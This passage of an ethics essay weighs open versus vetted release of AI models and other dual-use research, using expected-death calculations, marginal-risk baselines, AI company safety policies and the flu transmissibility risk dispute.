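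Byrne contrasts the swap with a case in which Gunslinger is practising with blanks and Annie secretly replaces one with a live round. When the gun goes off, he thinks, Annie has killed the victim. He tentatively suggests that this is because she created the risk, whereas in the swap she only increased an existing one. But in the release case there would be no attack without the release, so the developer creates the risk too. This seems to imply that if the attack came, the developer would have killed 10,000 people, which is hard to believe. Byrne could reply that some risk of dying in a terrorist attack existed all along, and he admits he cannot say how narrowly to describe the relevant risk.

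A simpler explanation is that the man with the blanks doesn't know his gun can kill, while an attacker knows what he is doing. If so, another person's informed choice affects whether the developer has killed anyone, but not whether the developer has wronged the victims.

Byrne also thinks that people can sometimes cancel a mere risk imposition. If Annie swaps the revolvers and then steals one of the four bullets, Ben's chance of dying returns to one in two, and she has not wronged him even if he dies. But not every reduction in risk cancels an imposition, so a developer may not be able to offset the risk of misuse by preventing deaths elsewhere. In another example, Annie steals two bullets from one gunslinger, who then fires an empty chamber at Ben. Later that day she gives a second gunslinger a deadlier revolver, and he kills Ben. The theft and the swap leave Ben's overall chance of dying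 unchanged, but Byrne is sure that she has wronged him. The 400 deaths that the model averts are an even poorer offset, because most of the people the release endangers get no reduction in risk. A tool that helped the police stop the same attacker would be more like stealing the bullet in the first example.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is a traditional principle for judging acts that have both a good effect and a foreseen bad one. It grew out of Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Aquinas held that a private person may never kill intentionally, but may use lethal force against an attacker, because the defender aims to save his own life and need not intend the attacker's death. Uniacke gives four conditions that such an act must meet:

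1. The act is good or at least neutral in itself.
2. The agent does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect does not come about through the bad one.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

Her own example is a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver swerves towards a pedestrian to avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing. She can check whether she intends to hit him by asking whether she would still have achieved her aim if she had happened to miss him. She would, so hitting him is not part of her aim.

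Making a model available seems neutral in itself, even if it arms a mass murderer, because Uniacke counts enabling another person's wrongdoing as part of the bad effect. The developer doesn't intend that effect, and would achieve everything it wants if no attack came. The attack isn't the means to the benefit either, since the model would avert the same 400 deaths without an attack.

A developer who hoped that an attack would frighten politicians into regulating AI would fail the conditions on intention and means. Douglas mentions that one possible benefit of dangerous work is showing how easily terrorists could make a weapon. Publishing research for that purpose would be different, because the demonstration might persuade politicians to take precautions without anybody carrying out an attack.

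According to Uniacke, those who accept the doctrine of double effect distinguish intending harm from foreseeing it because they think a bare instruction to save as many people as possible would permit using an innocent person as a human shield. But the distinction rarely decides a dual-use case, because hardly any researcher wants the misuse to happen. In the release case, open release and vetted access both meet the doctrine's first three conditions, so those conditions don't favor either option.

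The remaining condition is proportion. Averting 400 deaths may be important enough to compensate for 100 expected deaths, but the doctrine doesn't specify how to weigh them. Fuller versions give more weight to a certain harm than to a probable one, and require the agent to achieve the good effect without the bad one if possible. Uniacke's driver, for example, should at least sound her horn. Vetting users is a similar precaution, but it means averting 80 fewer deaths, while sounding the horn has no downside. Uniacke accepts that any reasonable reading of this requirement involves comparing burdens and risks, so the developer must still weigh 80 deaths against 90. Meeting the conditions also shows only that an act is permissible, so both policies could pass.

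Uniacke doesn't regard dual-use dilemmas as standard cases of double effect. The driver will almost certainly hit the pedestrian directly, whereas misuse is uncertain and depends on someone else's decision. Hähnel adds that dual-use problems often involve the intentions of groups, and that some dangers come from technologies whose consequences nobody can yet foresee. He still finds the doctrine useful for separating what people intend from what they can and cannot foresee. That claim is fair, but the distinction doesn't determine the terms on which research should be released.

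### What researchers owe to possible victims

A developer with good intentions still has to work out how much care to take. John Forge rejects a view he attributes to the philosopher John Mackie, that people are responsible only for what they intend. In ordinary life we also hold people responsible for results they foresaw, and sometimes for results they should have foreseen. Forge compares scientists to a railway guard, who is to blame for overlooking an open carriage door when a passenger would not be. He argues that scientists also have a special role, because their work affects other people so deeply.

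Forge's example of irresponsibility is the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who published nuclear data before the Second World War although his colleague Leo Szilard had urged him not to. The data were wrong, and German scientists seem to have taken no interest in them. Forge condemns the publication anyway, which makes sense if the duty depends on what a scientist can foresee rather than on what happens.

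Forge thinks scientists must not do research that can lead to harm unless they can justify it. He would encourage research that prevents harm, but not require it. He thinks scientists should justify dual-use work as if the bad use were its main purpose, and may cite a good use in its defence only if that use prevents harm. The 400 deaths averted would therefore count in favour of open release, but the hours the model saves its users would not. He would also keep risky results within a network of respected colleagues, which is much like vetted access.

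On this account, a developer who withholds the model breaks no rule, even though releasing it could have prevented 400 deaths. Forge treats harming and failing to help differently because a person can avoid harming anyone but cannot help everyone, so only a rule against harming can be impartial. This explains why nobody has a duty to cure every disease, but not why someone who has already built a life-saving tool may leave it unused.

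Other accounts limit the duty to what scientists can reasonably do. *Taking due care* (2008) proposes five criteria for what counts as a preventable harm and uses them to test suggested obligations for life scientists. In a dissertation described on the Ethics Blog, Frida Kuhlau argues that researchers should always consider the possible negative implications of their work, report activities of concern, and be prepared to limit the spread of results occasionally. These duties are sensible, but a developer could fulfil the first two, discover that open release has a 1% chance of leading to an attack, and still not know whether to restrict the release.

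Uniacke's account adds a duty that continues after release. She argues that people who give someone the means to do harm have a stronger obligation than others to prevent it. If a drunk customer reaches for his car keys, the bartender who served him must do more to stop him than the other drinkers must. Similarly, a developer should watch for misuse of its own model and try to stop it. Vetted access makes this easier because the developer knows who the users are.

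Miller proposes a "no means to harm" principle, which forbids people to foreseeably provide others with the means to do great harm intentionally, assuming that those others will do it if they get the chance. The principle has exceptions. For example, a society may give its police guns. Miller applies it to groups as well as individuals because researchers work jointly, building on and checking one another's results. Those who produce dangerous knowledge together are also jointly responsible for keeping it from people who would abuse it. He accepts that someone else's later wrongdoing may diminish their responsibility, but not that it necessarily removes it.

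This is a useful way to think about AI models, which may have hundreds of engineers, none of whom could have enabled an attack alone. Williams-Jones likewise argues that sharing responsibility for dual-use research does not diminish it. He would have people ask who can notice a risk and act on it. Without an answer, each engineer can assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. Scientists may also misjudge the risks of their own work, so *Addressing the risks of dual use research* recommends sharing responsibility with people who can assess those risks more impartially.

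### Whether deaths from misuse should count for less

If the attacker is chiefly to blame for the attack, perhaps the developer may give the resulting deaths less weight. Douglas lists three possible grounds for doing so: the scientist merely allows the harm, merely foresees it, and is at most an accomplice to someone else's wrongdoing. Douglas does not endorse these grounds, but he suggests that anyone who does could multiply the value of an outcome by an extra weight as well as by its probability. They would then have to say how large the discount is.

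If harm from misuse is discounted by half, open release is worth 400 − ½ × 100 = 350 and vetted access is worth 320 − ½ × 10 = 315. The discount moves open release from 10 behind vetted access to 35 ahead, although it changes nobody's chance of dying.

| Weight given to each death from the attack | Open release | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 320 |
| ½ | 350 | 315 |
| 1 | 300 | 310 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 |

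A discount is appealing partly because people confuse blame with importance. The shopkeeper deserves less blame than the man who stabbed his brother. But when the shopkeeper was deciding whether to sell the knife, the brother's life was no less important because someone else would do the stabbing. The attacker's freedom is already included in the calculation, since it is one reason the chance of an attack is 1% and not 100%.

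Discounting deaths from misuse can favor the product that is expected to kill more people. Suppose one model is expected to cause 190 deaths through misuse, and another 100 deaths through faulty medical advice. If both had the same benefits, a developer who gave misuse half weight would count the 190 deaths as 95 and have to choose the first model. The people at risk could reasonably ask why 90 more of them should die because the danger comes from criminals.

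The reasons for discounting the harm may also apply to the benefits. A model that detects cancer saves nobody unless a doctor acts on its results, so the developer's contribution to saving those lives is also indirect. If indirectness halves the weight of deaths in the attack, it should presumably halve the weight of deaths averted too. Open release would then be worth 150 and vetted access 155, which makes vetted access the better option again.

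The doctrine of double effect does not support the discount, even if the developer intends the rescues and only foresees the attack. The doctrine compares foreseen harm with intended harm. It may be worse to kill 100 people on purpose than to cause their deaths as a foreseen side effect. That would be a reason to give intended deaths extra weight, not to count a foreseen death for less than a death averted.

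One can even argue that deaths from misuse should count for more than other deaths. Many people think that enabling a killing is less serious than killing, but more serious than failing to save someone from a disease. The developer is choosing between enabling deaths in an attack and failing to prevent deaths from other causes. If enabling is more serious, each death in the attack should have a weight above one. Uniacke's view that people have a special obligation to prevent harm they have enabled also supports this weighting. But the patients whom the model would have saved can still reply that they lose just as much as the attacker's victims.

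It therefore seems best to start by giving harm from misuse its full weight. Open release would come out ahead only if that harm were discounted by more than one ninth, and none of Douglas's three grounds clearly supports a discount that large when the alternative is vetted access.

### From viruses to language models

The debate about misuse developed largely around pathogens. When ethicists first extended it to language models, they had in mind GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early text generators from OpenAI, and worried mainly about mass-produced disinformation. They defended comparing fake news with a weaponised virus by arguing that the amount of harm matters more than the mechanism. That is right in principle, but it does not show that the amounts are similar, and harm to public debate is much harder to measure than deaths.

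One idea borrowed from the life sciences is that misuse has several stages. Someone has to make a discovery, and a malicious person has to obtain it and use it effectively. Researchers can therefore reduce the danger before a discovery is made, by choosing safer projects, and other people can reduce it afterwards. For example, vaccination limits the harm from a stolen virus, and readers who recognise false stories are harder for a propagandist to mislead. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, favours measures early in the research process because AI is so difficult to govern.

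Another proposal would adapt the categories that American biosecurity advisers drew up in 2007 to identify worrying experiments, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective. Research on language models would count as dual-use research of concern if it met similar criteria. Developers would then have independent testers look for harmful abilities before release, and would mark machine-written text in a way that software could detect.

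The analogy with biology is weaker for general-purpose AI models, because the biological categories describe particular results. A committee can ask whether an experiment would make a virus more transmissible, but a general-purpose model has no single result to examine, and its users may find abilities that the testers missed. Hähnel distinguishes the direct dangers of a tool such as CRISPR, which edits genes and could help someone produce a biological agent, from the indirect dangers of large language models. He thinks new AI technologies can create further dual-use problems almost by themselves. The benefits of a general-purpose model are equally open-ended, so it is harder to judge whether they are proportionate to the risks than it would be for a study that aims at one vaccine.

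A researcher who publishes a paper usually has no contact with its readers and no way to stop them from using it, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request, notice a suspicious pattern and close an account. Such a company is like the bartender, who sees each customer, while a company that releases its model openly is like the researcher. The life-science debate may therefore understate what a company that runs its own model owes to possible victims, since the company has more opportunities to intervene than a biologist does after publishing.

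A reader who misuses a paper must also carry out every harmful step themselves. An AI system that writes and runs the code for a cyberattack carries out some of those steps itself, even if a person asked it to. Hähnel considers the possibility that future systems will set their own purposes. If such a system killed people without being told to, the developer would have no attacker to blame.

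## Counting only the risk a release adds

The release case assumes that there would be no attack without the release. Real developers can seldom assume this, because would-be attackers also have textbooks, search engines and other companies' models. The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it. Suppose a rival's openly available model already creates a 0.9% chance of the attack this year. If openly releasing the developer's model would raise that chance to 1%, the release would add 0.1 percentage points, or 10 expected deaths, to the 90 already expected without it.

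### Choosing a baseline

This way of counting became prominent in the debate about open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues criticised studies that showed an AI model helping with a harmful task but did not compare it with the help people could already get. Instructions for growing a bacterium are less alarming if the same text is on Wikipedia. They proposed six steps for assessing an open model:

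1. Identify the threat, including who might misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Assess how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk. This conclusion is easy to misread as a finding that the risk was small. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same kind of comparison when it advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

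Companies have since applied the idea to their own models, whether open or closed, and some have changed the baseline for comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes several possible baselines. An analyst might compare a new model with a world where an attacker has no AI at all, only the models of 2023, or whatever competitors now offer. A model slightly better than its rivals could add a great deal of risk relative to the 2023 baseline and almost none relative to the competitor baseline, so a claim that marginal risk is low means little until the baseline is known.

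A single company may use more than one baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a danger level for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. To decide whether a model has reached that level, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world with only the best AI of 2023. But when deciding whether to go ahead with a risky model, Anthropic may consider the risks from other companies' current systems.

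### The same baseline for benefits

A rival's model also provides some of the benefits of the developer's model. If it already provides 90% of them, it averts 360 of the 400 deaths, and open release averts only 40 more. The ratio of benefit to harm is still 4 to 1 (40 to 10, compared with the original 400 to 100), but the net benefit falls from 300 lives to 30.

The next table adds vetted access, on the assumption that it provides 80% of the benefit of open release with a tenth of the risk.

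| What the developer counts | Open release | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| No rival exists | 400 – 100 = 300 | 320 – 10 = 310 |
| The rival's effect on both risk and benefit | 40 – 10 = 30 | 32 – 1 = 31 |
| The rival's effect on risk only | 400 – 10 = 390 | 320 – 1 = 319 |
| The rival's effect on benefit only | 40 – 100 = –60 | 32 – 10 = 22 |

A developer who counts only the added risk but claims the whole benefit makes open release look 13 times as good as it is, and better than vetted access. A critic who counts the whole risk but only the added benefit calculates a net loss of 60 lives when there is actually a small net benefit.

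The ratio stays the same here only because the rival supplies 90% of both the risk and the benefit, and in practice the two shares could be very different. If the rival's model already gives an attacker everything he needs, a second model adds no risk, though it may still help patients whose language the rival's model handles badly. If instead the rival has excellent safeguards, averting 396 deaths and creating only a 0.1% chance of the attack, open release would avert four more deaths and cause 90.

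A careless release is therefore easier to justify when a company's rivals are careless too. Many people will find it odd that one company's recklessness should expand what another is permitted to do. But if the attacker really has another source, a safeguard against him protects nobody and may keep the model from people it would help.

### What publication gives attackers and defenders

A release can also reduce existing risks by helping the people who defend against them. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe make this argument about AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publishing research may help both those who want to misuse it and those who want to prevent misuse, so the effect depends on who gains more. The attackers' gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. The defenders' gain depends on how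 much effort goes into finding a solution, whether an effective one exists and how hard it is to get people to adopt it.

Computer security researchers have long faced this trade-off. When they find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker first, often allowing 90 days for a repair, and then publish. Publication puts pressure on the maker to fix the flaw and tells users why they should install the update. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that disclosure in software often helps defenders more than attackers, but warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their own work. No software update can stop people trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, for example, so publishing a better voice-cloning method may help fraudsters for years.

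Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year on a group of organisations, and half succeed. Someone publishes a tool that finds software flaws, and the number of attempts doubles to 20. If every organisation uses the tool to repair its software, and this cuts the success rate to 20%, successful attacks fall from five to four. If only half of them do, the average success rate is 35% and successful attacks rise to seven. The tool is the same in both cases, so whether publishing it does more good than harm depends on how many organisations use it to repair their software.

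By 2025 there was direct evidence that AI could do both parts of the defenders' work, finding flaws and repairing them. The US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge that August, and the competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. A month earlier, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a common database program, that only attackers had known about.

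These results support the hope that AI can strengthen defence, but the systems found more flaws than they repaired, even in a contest that rewarded repairs. Outside a contest, someone must also check each repair and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer without the repair. The evidence also covers only software. If the attack in the release case used a pathogen, defenders would need vaccines, protective equipment and hospital beds, which take far longer to supply than a software update.

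In the version of the release case with a rival, suppose open release adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an attack but helps defenders cut the existing risk from 0.9% to 0.7%. The total risk falls to 0.8%, so the marginal risk is negative and the release averts ten expected deaths. If vetted access reached the same defenders, however, the total would be about 0.71%. The benefit to defence is therefore a strong reason to give defenders the model, but it supports open release only if the developer could not find or check many of the defenders who need the model, such as volunteers who maintain free software.

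### Small shares that add up

Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of the attack. Each can truthfully call its share small, but together they raise the chance by one percentage point, which means 100 expected deaths.

The total is not in itself an objection. If each model also averts 40 deaths, the ten together avert 400, which saves a net 300 lives, the same as under open release in the original case. The problem comes from comparing each share with a limit. A regulator who approves any release that adds less than 0.2 points will approve all ten, and would approve a hundred. The threshold that let a landowner spread a chemical among a million people downstream has the same flaw, except that here the risk is divided among those who impose it rather than those who bear it.

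In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover illustrated the mistake with a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. On the next, each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say he harmed nobody, but all the villagers go hungry again. Glover proposed counting each bandit as doing a hundredth of the harm to each villager. A calculation of expected deaths already includes such small contributions, because it counts 0.1 percentage points as ten deaths rather than rounding them down to zero.

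Counting only the added risk does not help when the models are substitutes for one another. Suppose the ten models are identical, any one of them would give the attacker a 1% chance, and having several gives him nothing extra. Each model adds no risk when the other nine are available, so all ten marginal risks are zero although the total is 100 expected deaths. The marginal benefits are zero too, since the other nine would avert the same 400 deaths.

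If all ten developers switched from open release to vetted access, the net benefit would rise from 300 lives to 310. No developer can achieve this alone, because an attacker who fails one company's checks will use another company's open model. Each developer can therefore be right that its own open release makes no difference, even though switching together would save ten more lives.

One way to divide the total is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could arrive. It assigns each of the ten developers 10 deaths caused and 40 averted. These shares add up to the true total, so they are useful for setting a levy or apportioning blame. But they don't measure the effect of one developer withholding its model, which in this case would change nothing. Because each developer's decision makes no difference on its own, someone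 who can bind all ten needs to compare whole sets of policies rather than rely on ten accurate reports of marginal risk.

### Whether it matters that someone else would do it

People in the arms trade, the tobacco industry and AI have defended their work by saying that someone else would do it if they did not. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George is an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he declines, the job will go to another chemist, who will pursue the research with much more zeal.

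A consequentialist will probably tell George to take the job, because refusing would not stop the research, would leave his family poorer, and might speed up the weapons' development. Williams thought this reasoning was too simple because it treats George's deepest convictions as one more consideration that can be outweighed by what other people would do.

The consequentialist defence depends on how likely a replacement is and when it would arrive, which the claim that someone else would do it "anyway" leaves unstated. If there is a 70% chance that another company would release an equivalent open model this year, and otherwise none would be available, the developer's own release would add on average 30% of the original effects, or 30 deaths caused and 120 averted. If the other model would certainly appear in six months, releasing now brings forward half a year's effects, or about 50 deaths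 caused and 200 averted.

The defence is stronger in George's case because his replacement would do more harm than he would. AI companies that describe themselves as cautious argue similarly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that a company that built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. Other companies might copy its safety techniques, for example, or match its practices to attract staff. If so, the company's participation has a negative marginal risk even though its models add risk. This claim is hard to test because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic.

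The objection from complicity is that a person can be wrongly involved in a harm without making it more likely. A hired killer is not excused because another killer would have taken the contract. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, which involved thousands of airmen, almost none of whom individually affected the outcome. He holds that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally join in, regardless of how much difference they make. This fits the airmen better than the developer, who shares no plan with the attacker. Suzanne Uniacke's view, that people must answer for harm when they foreseeably supply the means for it, fits the developer better. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells a murderer his knife is still to blame even if the murderer could have bought one next door.

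Avoiding complicity seems a poor reason to withhold something that would save lives. If the attack is equally likely whether or not the developer releases the model, and releasing it would prevent 40 other deaths, then 40 more patients die when the developer withholds it to avoid a connection with the attack. Those patients could fairly complain that they were denied help for that reason.

But an appeal to replacement usually undermines the benefits as well. If another company would have released an equivalent model, that model would have helped treat the same patients, so the release adds little risk or benefit for the public. It does add revenue and market share for the company that releases first. Those are weak grounds for supplying a mass murderer's tool, even one he could have found elsewhere, so the complicity objection has some force here.

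### How each release changes the next baseline

Marginal analysis usually treats what other developers do as fixed, but a release may change it. Suppose a developer's release adds 0.1 points to the risk and prompts two rivals to release models they would otherwise have held back, each adding another 0.1 points. The decision has then added 30 expected deaths, not 10. The benefits also triple if the rivals' models are as useful as the developer's own, but they may be less useful, since a company that rushes a release to keep up has less time to test it.

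A baseline made of competitors' products can also rise with each release. Suppose each new developer allows itself 10% more risk than the riskiest model already on the market. If the first model creates a 0.1% chance of an attack, the tenth model after it will create a chance of about 0.26%, though each developer can report that it went only slightly beyond existing practice.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, measured risk against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, explicitly to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic therefore could not justify posing a danger by pointing out that a rival's model already posed it.

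Restraint may also spread by the same mechanism. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also concedes that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Amodei has a large stake in the answer, and he doesn't say how the two effects compare in size. A full analysis of marginal risk would need an estimate of both.

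### What company policies allow

GovAI reports that the safety frameworks of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all suggest that the company takes account of its competitors' models when it judges marginal risk. A company that does this might weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with worse safeguards.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in December. It allows the company to continue developing and deploying AI even if it judges that systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its marginal risk, it must cover four additional subjects in its Risk Report, a document it publishes every three to six months:

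- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation.

Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. In the version of the release case with a rival, this would mean reporting the 1% chance of an attack as well as the 0.1 points the release adds.

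The required approvals depend on how much a decision to go ahead relies on marginal risk. Ordinarily the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. If it plays only a minor role, the company must still do the additional analysis but doesn't need the additional approval, so somebody at the company has to decide whether the role is major.

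Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its rivals do. The strictest apply only to highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic clearly has the lead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. For any model, it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay a release to do this.

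OpenAI's clause is shorter. When it announced an update to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

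Google DeepMind ties its safeguards to its competitors' conduct more loosely. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended mitigations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

The release case suggests when such clauses should apply. Suppose the developer already uses vetted access when the rival openly releases the model that creates a 0.9% chance of the attack. Moving to open release would avert eight more deaths but cause nine, so the rival's carelessness is not a reason to relax. The developer would have a reason if the rival's model gave the attacker everything he needed, because vetting would then prevent no deaths, while open release would still avert eight. OpenAI's first condition, properly applied, would distinguish these situations. Its third is weaker, since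 a company could decide that an extra 0.09 percentage points was not a "meaningful" increase, and ten companies could each decide the same.

### The companies' reasons and their critics

Anthropic's main reason is that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if it stopped to improve its safeguards and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. When it introduced the new version in February, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often could not show whether a model had reached a danger level, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. An outside report had concluded that the highest level of security for a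 model's files could not yet be reached without help from national security agencies.

The change was less abrupt than it looked. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy had always contained an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger levels without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it might relax if others were lax. It now starts from weaker commitments that it will strengthen if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. It has kept the safeguards it already had.

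Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy, because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They came to think that openly abandoning the commitment was better than keeping it and using the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. But the temptation remains, because even without a promise to escape, Anthropic still needs that argument to justify going ahead when the total risk is high.

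GovAI objects that competitors' models are hard to assess from outside. A company may overestimate what a rival's model can do, or wrongly conclude that its safeguards are weaker. Suppose the developer believes the rival's model creates a 0.9% chance of the attack, but the true figure is 0.3%. Open release would still bring the total to 1%, so it would add 70 expected deaths instead of 10, while averting only 40. GovAI also points out that some risks do not overlap. A chatbot that gives bad health advice endangers each person who uses it, so a company that lowers its safeguards puts more of its own users at risk, no matter how careless its rivals have been.

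The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic's commitments do not cover the most likely situation, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead. Anthropic has since added that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments do not cover, but it does not promise to do so. Thezvi would also require the board and the trust to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, whether or not the company relies on marginal risk. This seems sensible, because under the present rule executives can avoid the stricter procedure by describing their reasons differently, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

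Others object that a company should not treat the baseline as fixed. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose, but whether they are unavoidable depends partly on what companies and governments do. The online essay *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that a company which feels forced to charge ahead because others are should be begging world leaders to end the race. Williams and Freund made a milder complaint in early 2026, when they judged that Anthropic had done less to obtain regulation than its own reasoning required.

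In his November essay, Amodei went further and proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and limits on the speed of AI development. He still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but he no longer treats the pace of the field as something a company can only adapt to. If the law limited what every developer could release, a company could no longer cite an unregulated rival to explain why its own share of the risk was small.

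## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

The release case puts the chance of an attack under open release at exactly 1%. A real developer would have to estimate that chance without a long record of similar releases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people hardly ever know probabilities outside textbook examples about fair dice and coins, so treating them as known simplifies the decision. That simplification does little harm with a machine part whose failure rate engineers have recorded for years. With a new technology, two experts' estimates may differ enough to support opposite policies.

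### Two estimates for the same experiments

The dispute over making flu viruses more transmissible is an extreme example. In 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States paused funding for such experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated how many people an accident might kill. They multiplied four figures:

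1. American high-containment laboratories had reported four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
2. An infection with a transmissible flu virus would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading around the world.
3. The resulting pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people.
4. It would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected.

The first two figures imply a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that a laboratory would start a pandemic in a given year. The other two imply between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. Each laboratory-year would therefore cause somewhere between 1,700 and 1.6 million expected deaths. (The article first printed lower death tolls, which its authors later corrected.)

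Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory in Rotterdam had carried out one of the H5N1 studies, calculated in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Even with the highest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's death tolls, that comes to less than 0.05 expected deaths a year. The two upper estimates differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

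Both sides used the same accident records. Fouchier noted that none of the four infections involved a virus, and he counted each worker's years instead of each laboratory's, so he started from a rate of less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He then reduced his estimate further to account for his laboratory's precautions and the properties of its viruses. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed every reduction.

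| Reason for lowering the risk | Fouchier divides by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of workers | About 3 | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The records already include prompt treatment |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic |
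| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the figure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The researchers had justified the work by its relevance to people |

These factors alone divide the risk by almost 3 million. The starting rate is also too low. If nothing happens in *n* years of observation, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 3/*n*, not 1/*n*.

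A more serious problem is that multiplying the factors assumes that the precautions fail independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. If all three are in the same factory hall, one fire could destroy them all, so the chance that they all fail is higher than one in a billion. An unnoticed infection would similarly defeat two precautions at once, because the worker would get neither drugs nor quarantine. If one infection in ten went unnoticed and spread as usual, Fouchier's two factors of 100 would together reduce the danger about tenfold instead of 10,000-fold.

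The precautions also protect people only while the virus stays in the laboratory that takes them. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which dangerous material left a high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was safe. Even the best cabinets and training cannot prevent an accident once the material is in a different laboratory.

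Any estimate as low as Fouchier's is also hard to believe because the calculation itself could be wrong. Suppose there is only a one-in-1,000 chance that he has made a serious mistake and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.01% a year, is correct. The chance of a pandemic is then at least one in 10 million a year, over 3,000 times his upper estimate for the whole laboratory.

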